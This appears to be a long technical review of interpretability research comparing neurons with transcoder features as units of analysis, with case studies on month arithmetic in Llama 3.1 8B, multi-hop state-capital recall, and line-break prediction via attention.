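In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copies alone gave about the same similarity, while the other learned features alone gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

This test favors learned features that copy single neurons, because the MLP's own Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. But a learned feature that correctly merged several neurons would also improve the match, so the low score of the features that aren't copies counts against them. The test covers only very small changes to the input, and a learned feature might still describe what happens when the input changes a lot.

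### What single neurons miss

The best evidence for learned features comes from the same experiments. Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs had found that transcoders reproduced an MLP's output and preserved the model's predictions better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept only the largest activations. When they added their correcting matrix to each layer, the neurons preserved the predictions better than the transcoders, but the transcoders still reproduced the output vectors better.

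They infer that some of what a transcoder reproduces doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correcting matrices partly to preserve the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained only for accurate output and sparsity. The comparison may therefore favour the neurons.

Transcoders outperform neurons most clearly at detecting two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the single unit that best distinguished the phrase from texts with only one of its words in that position. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it contained the phrase for 75.6% of the selected transcoder features and none of the selected neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% for the transcoder, 0.6% for neurons, and 2.6% for a transcoder trained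 with a more standard method.

So a real model probably doesn't have a neuron that responds only to "in New York". Groups of neurons still contain the information, since classifiers that read eight neurons detected the phrases almost perfectly. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". It is less clear whether the model itself treats each phrase as a unit, as the transcoder does.

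Neurons do better with broader properties, such as sentiment or the language of a text. On 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron was more accurate on average than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested, though only slightly in Llama 3.1 8B.

Another weakness of neurons showed up in a test where a language model got ten passages for each of two units and had to match another passage to the right unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages were those that most strongly activated each unit, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the full range of activations.

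Gemma 3 4B's translation of the Russian word for "red" shows what a transcoder can add. Three neurons in layer 22 are active:

- One responds to "red" but also to "transparent".
- One responds to various colours and to the word "color".
- One responds to words that look or sound similar, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

One of the transcoders has learned features that respond only to "red". The output direction of one such feature is roughly 0.68 of the first neuron's plus 0.38 of the second's, with small amounts of two others. The feature is present in the original layer as a combination of neurons, but no single neuron corresponds to it.

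The neuron account fits early layers worst. In attribution graphs for Gemma 3 27B, copies made up 70% of the learned features in the last third of the layers but only 22% in the first third. In every transcoder tested, copies made up at most 33% of the features in the first third. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would agree with the signs of superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found in those layers.

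### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Most of these results come from models without mixture-of-experts layers, but most of the largest open models now have them. These layers have many more neurons, so each neuron could be more specialised. In the phrase test, neurons in the selectable experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched 20.1% of the phrases, while Gemma 3 4B's neurons matched none.

Transcoders are also less useful here because the MLP is already about as wide as they are. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 262,144 learned features on it, enough to copy almost every neuron twice, once for each sign, but the features copied only 25.6% of the neurons. The researchers recommend transcoders at least four times as wide as the MLP, which is impractical for these models.

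An expert might seem a natural unit of study, but researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the layer's output over a set of texts:

$$I_n = \|o_n\|\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, a_{n,t})^2}$$

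Here $o_n$ is the neuron's output weights, $a_{n,t}$ its activation on token $t$, and $p_t$ the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert (zero if the expert isn't selected). The top 6.25% of neurons in each layer were compared across samples of several kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of their top neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

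The neurons for one kind of text are concentrated in certain experts. On average, 13–23% of a layer's experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected only for that kind of text. The same experts also held neurons for other kinds of text. This may explain the disagreement, because the router can send medical text to some experts more often than to others even though no expert is purely medical.

Dividing a model into neurons is useful in practice too. After Zhou and colleagues deleted the least important quarter of the neurons across all experts, the models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. In one model, this worked better than deleting whole experts.

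These results are stronger evidence against treating experts as units than for treating single neurons as units. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, 6.25% of a layer is 8,192 neurons, and membership in such a large set is little evidence of what any one neuron represents. The sets also partly reflect the format of the text. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks on the same subject shared only about 35% of their neurons.

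### Groups, subspaces, curves and weights

Besides single neurons and learned features, another candidate for the unit of analysis is a small group of neurons that work together. If groups are the right unit, ablating one member should have little effect, while ablating the whole group should remove a particular behaviour.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding in advance what they should do:

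1. For each of about 10 million prompts, they used gradients to find the five neurons in every layer that most affected the top prediction.
2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would suggest.
3. An algorithm divided the resulting network into tightly linked groups of at most 128 neurons.
4. On new prompts, they set a group's activations to zero to see whether the prediction changed. They also kept the group and set the other neurons in the same layers to zero, to see whether the prediction survived.

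One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial". On most prompts that end in "an", keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers barely changed the prediction. The ten were these six and four others that rank among the most important for over 20% of all prompts. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, as expected if they work as a group, so a researcher who ablated neurons one by one would have missed them.

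The search found thousands of groups, but they explained at least one layer's contribution for only 10.3% of new prompts, and at least twelve layers' contributions for 3.3%. For the rest, the search may have missed the right groups, or the computation may involve too many neurons at once.

A subspace is another possible unit. The neurons that add numbers in Llama 3.1 8B write into a space of just 16 dimensions. If that subspace is the right unit, any set of axes within it should describe the computation equally well, and separate training runs should find different directions that span the same space. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most transcoder features that write into the space copy one of the neurons, and that some of the others had no noticeable effect when removed. The neurons' own axes therefore seem to be special even within this subspace.

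Some properties vary continuously, and a model may store them along a curve. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line. When Shabalin and Piotrowski averaged Gemma 3 4B's vectors at each character position, the averages formed a smooth spiral in layers 18 to 22. Single neurons respond to overlapping stretches of this spiral, and seven of the eight clearest transcoder features in layer 20 follow the response of one neuron.

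If the curve is the real unit, there is no correct number of learned features for it. A wider transcoder would cut the curve into shorter pieces, and each training run would cut it in different places. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that this might be why many learned features don't recur, but they haven't tested it. If the curve is the real unit, moving a vector along the spiral should also gradually shift where the model predicts the line will end.

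The last alternative is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. This means writing a model's matrices as a sum of simpler matrices and looking for a division in which only a few parts matter for any given text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for single weights are an extreme version of this. Because the parts add up to the original weights, there is no reconstruction error. A part can include weights from many neurons, and one neuron can belong to several parts. If this account is right, changing one part should remove one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings without affecting the others, which ablating the neuron can't do.

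## Predictions traced through attention and neurons in working models, 2025 to 2026

In a few cases, researchers have used neurons to follow a prediction most of the way through a working model, though neurons may not be the right unit for every purpose. In the most detailed case, Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, "What month is six months after August?" To predict "February", the model has to combine two facts from different tokens, which it does by adding 6 and 8.

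### Why the answer doesn't come from a circle of months

In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, with December next to January. Small transformers trained on clock-style arithmetic also compute with circles. Llama could therefore plausibly find the month six months after August by starting at August on the circle and rotating by six months.

The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months on a circle. With January as month 1 and offsets of up to 24 months, it answered every question correctly when the sum of the month and the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when the sum was higher. If it were adding on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

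### Patching a subspace

Feucht and colleagues used patching to find out what the model does instead. They ran the model on two prompts, copied part of a vector from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. Copying the whole vector would transfer all its information at once, so they looked for a small subspace that carries only the month, or only the offset.

Let $x_o$ be the vector in the original run, $x_c$ the vector in the other run, and $R$ a matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The patched vector is

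$$x = x_o + (x_c - x_o)\,R R^{T}$$

Inside the subspace spanned by the columns of $R$, $x$ is equal to $x_c$. In every other direction it is still $x_o$.

Gradient descent finds $R$ while the model stays fixed. Patching the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, which is two months after October. Eight dimensions were enough for months. Just before the MLP in layer 18 (the nineteenth layer, since numbering starts at 0), patching the month worked in 93% of test cases and patching the offset worked in 98%. Right after this MLP, patching the month mostly failed, but patching the answer worked in 85%.

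Together with patches at other layers and positions, this gives the following account:

1. By layer 15, attention has copied the offset, "six", to the last position.
2. In layer 18, attention seems to copy the month there too. Patching the vector at "August" changes the answer before that layer but not after it.
3. The MLP in layer 18 combines the two into 14.
4. Later layers turn 14 into "February".

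The high success rates are less impressive than they look, because gradient descent optimized the subspaces to make the patches work. The test pairs were new, but they came from the same 190 or so questions as the training pairs.

The evidence that the MLP produces 14 and not "February" doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers tested the subspaces on a task they had not trained them for. They patched the answer from month questions into ordinary sums. With a patch from "six months after August", the model completed an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes with 114. More than 60% of such patches gave the expected number, counting those that were too high by exactly 100, and none gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both mean September. In the other direction, a patch from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer month questions with "February".

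The same approach worked for hours of the day. For weekdays, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. Another test worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Several clocks at once

The model represents the sum on several circles, like clock faces with different numbers of hours. On a face with $T$ hours, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$, so 4, 14 and 24 are all at 144° on a ten-hour face. Earlier studies had found such circles in models doing arithmetic, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers but not a twelve-month year.

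Feucht and colleagues tested whether month questions use the circles by locating them with ordinary sums only, then rotating them in month questions. Rotating them to the position for 6 moved the average answer to June. But the circles had to be enlarged to ten times their normal size, and the results varied a lot between prompts. The circles influence the answer, but later layers probably use other information as well.

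### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The next step was to find the neurons that write the sum. For each neuron in the layer-18 MLP, the researchers measured how much of its output weights $o_n$ lies in the answer subspace for ordinary addition:

$$\omega_n = \frac{\|o_n R\|}{\|o_n\|}$$

This subspace has 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would score about 0.06. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of that MLP's neurons, scored above 0.4, a cut-off chosen by eye. Those 28 included every neuron that passed the same test for months or for weekdays, and all but one of those that passed it for hours.

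Each of the 28 neurons has a period. A neuron with a period of 10 has similar activations for sums of 4, 14 and 24, and its output weights point into the plane of the ten-hour clock. Two neurons have a period of 2 and six have a period of 5.

These are gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input, and many use one reading for each fact. One period-5 neuron has a high gate reading when the starting hour is a multiple of five and a high up reading when the offset is one more than a multiple of five, so the product is large for "six hours after 15:00". The gated "in New York" neuron also uses one reading for each fact.

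Multiplication is useful here because it can add angles. If the hour is at angle $\alpha$ and the offset at angle $\beta$, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For example, four hours after 18:00 is 22:00. On the ten-hour clock, 18 is at 288° and 4 is at 144°. The first line gives $-0.25 + 0.56 = 0.31$ and the second gives $0.77 + 0.18 = 0.95$. These are the coordinates of the point at 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 22. Four idealised neurons could do this calculation, each computing one product.

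Real neurons can only approximate it, partly because the gate has a soft threshold. For this prompt, Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's output weights, scaled by its activation, as an arrow on the clock face for its period. On the faces with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the arrows add up to one that points roughly at 22, though no single arrow has to point there.

The paper counts 17 of the 28 neurons as splitting the two inputs this way on the hours questions. The criterion is a little loose, because it requires the gate weights and the up weights each to favour one input by at least 50%, but not to favour different inputs. On ordinary sums, no neuron splits the inputs, and the two numbers are harder to patch separately.

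It may seem wasteful to have so many clocks, since the one with 100 hours could represent all these sums alone. But on that clock, 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart, while on the two-hour clock they are on opposite sides. Suppose the model scored each candidate by adding up the cosines of the angles between it and 22 on the four faces:

| Candidate | All four periods | Without period 2 |
|---|---|---|
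| 22 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 21 or 23 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 or 42 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Without the two-hour clock, the neighbouring numbers score much closer to the right answer. Similarly, when the researchers ablated the two period-2 neurons in month questions, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours.

As the last row shows, these clocks can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, because all four periods divide 20. The clocks with 50 and 100 hours could, but their neurons were almost inactive on this prompt, so some other part of the model must supply the rough size of the number.

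### What happens without the 28 neurons

The next table gives the model's accuracy when the 28 neurons are set to zero, and when every other neuron in the same MLP is. Offsets cover one full cycle, and the sums use numbers from 1 to 100:

| Task | Whole model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
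| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Feucht and colleagues chose the 28 neurons by the direction in which they write, not by an earlier ablation, so keeping only these neurons is a real test of the selection. Performance falls only slightly when the layer's other 14,308 neurons are removed, but the 28 are not the whole circuit, because all other layers and all attention heads still work as usual. Most of the additional errors on sums occur when both numbers are large, which the researchers take to mean that their cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

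Ablation also hurt performance on reworded questions, but the model is much worse at some of those even without ablation. It answered 51% correctly when the question was about a birthday some months away, and 19% when it was about a pregnant woman's due date. The circuit describes how the model answers plainly worded questions that it handles well.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the transcoder features that write into this subspace. The transcoder with the most of them has 87, of which 63 closely match addition neurons in output direction. They subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output:

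| Features removed | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 that match neurons less well | About the same |
| The 63 that match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. The last two rows don't quite fit that conclusion. If the 24 did nothing, removing them along with the 63 shouldn't cause a further drop of 45 points. The 24 may be a partial backup that matters only once the 63 are gone. Either way, the features that match neurons have an effect of their own, which supports the original finding.

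### From 14 to February

The conversion from 14 to "February" is the least understood step. The circle of months appears at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, so the conversion probably happens between layer 18 and those layers. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does it.

Many of the errors also seem to arise there. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct total is 30. When the researchers patched the answer from such failed questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total 63% of the time. Its accuracy on the month questions was 100% for totals up to 12, 68% for totals from 13 to 24, and 31% for totals from 25 to 36. A general rule for subtracting 12 would probably hold up better, so the model may have learned pairs such as "14 is February", with less training on the higher ones. This is a guess, but the model is also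 poor at explicit questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod 12?"

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the account by trying to repair the model on totals of up to 96, where it gets only 36.3% right. They added a small set of weights and trained them to move the representations of the month and the offset onto more perfect circles at layer 18. This raised accuracy to 73.3% without using the correct answers, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on the answers.

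This is good evidence that the circles matter. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy barely changed, at 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain, so the training must have changed something else that the gain depends on. If the conversion to months is the main bottleneck, it makes sense that cleaner inputs to the addition would not help much on their own.

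### Dallas, Texas, Austin

"What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" also requires identifying Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs built from a cross-layer transcoder, the method of *Circuit Tracing*. Arora and colleagues later tried to trace it with plain neurons in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

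They used RelP, the one-pass estimate of each neuron's contribution, and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens. This gave 257 neurons, after they had excluded 12 by hand. They then read the neurons' automatic descriptions, picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups. To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4:

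| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The changes fit the groups' proposed roles. The most informative change came from suppressing the "Texas" group, which made the model name the capital of a different state. This suggests that "Texas" is a separate step, and that the part that produces a capital still works without it. If the model associated Dallas directly with Austin, there would be no reason for another state capital to replace Austin.

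Arora and colleagues don't explain why the "state" group had no such effect. The word "capital" may make the neurons for "state" unnecessary, or some of the other 234 neurons may do the same job. Steering could also have changed the probabilities without changing which token was most likely.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group responds, according to its description, to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value on 50 questions about different cities. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

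The six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, using a different unit of analysis. That is encouraging for neurons as a unit of analysis, but the researchers already knew the categories when they made their selection. Someone who reads 257 descriptions with six categories in mind will probably find a few that fit each. Some of the chosen neurons fit only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the steering factor separately for each group, which makes it easier to find one that works. The steering tests show that most of the chosen groups affect the answer, but not that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it.

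Like attribution graphs, RelP circuits don't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. That omission may be minor in the Dallas example, but in other tasks, choosing where to attend is part of the calculation.

### Line breaks: a comparison inside an attention head

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters, and the lines before it suggest a limit of about 50. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the next token should be a line break. In a second version, about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

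The model sees tokens and not characters, so it has to work out three things:

1. **How long is the line so far?** Heads in the first two layers estimate this. A typical one attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens. No single head is accurate, but the sum of several is.
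2. **How much room is left?** Later heads compare the count with the width of the previous line, which the model stores at the line break.
3. **Does the next word fit?** Near the end of the model, the room left and the length of the likely next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't.

The second step happens inside the attention score. The model stores both the count and the width along curves, much like positions on a circle. Suppose the count $i$ is at angle $\theta i$ and the width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. A head whose query-key matrix turns one of them by $\delta$ characters gets a score proportional to

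$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \delta)\big)$$

This score is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters are left. Rotary position embedding lets a head find the previous token in the same way, but here the head compares two quantities the model has calculated itself. A count stored as a plain number would not work, because the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps rising instead of peaking at the end of the line.

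Real heads come close to this. Before the head applies its matrices, a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside the head, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. One such head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do, and they left the MLPs out of their analysis of the counting. Attention also performs nonlinear computation in the comparison with the line width, because its pattern depends on both stored numbers.

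To test the account, the researchers replaced the stored count at the last two words with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. They also used the account to find inputs that would mislead the model. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where a line's count may have to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the same heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested disrupted the prediction much less. The most disruptive strings were mainly ones found in code, and they also tended to draw the heads' attention.

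The study leaves open how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines of different lengths, and how it handles words of more than one token. Some evidence suggests that the stored count matters in other models too. Todd and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B misplaced line breaks by an average of 13.5 characters, for widths of up to 300. Training it only to store the count along a more regular curve reduced the error to 7.3 characters, while training it on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6.
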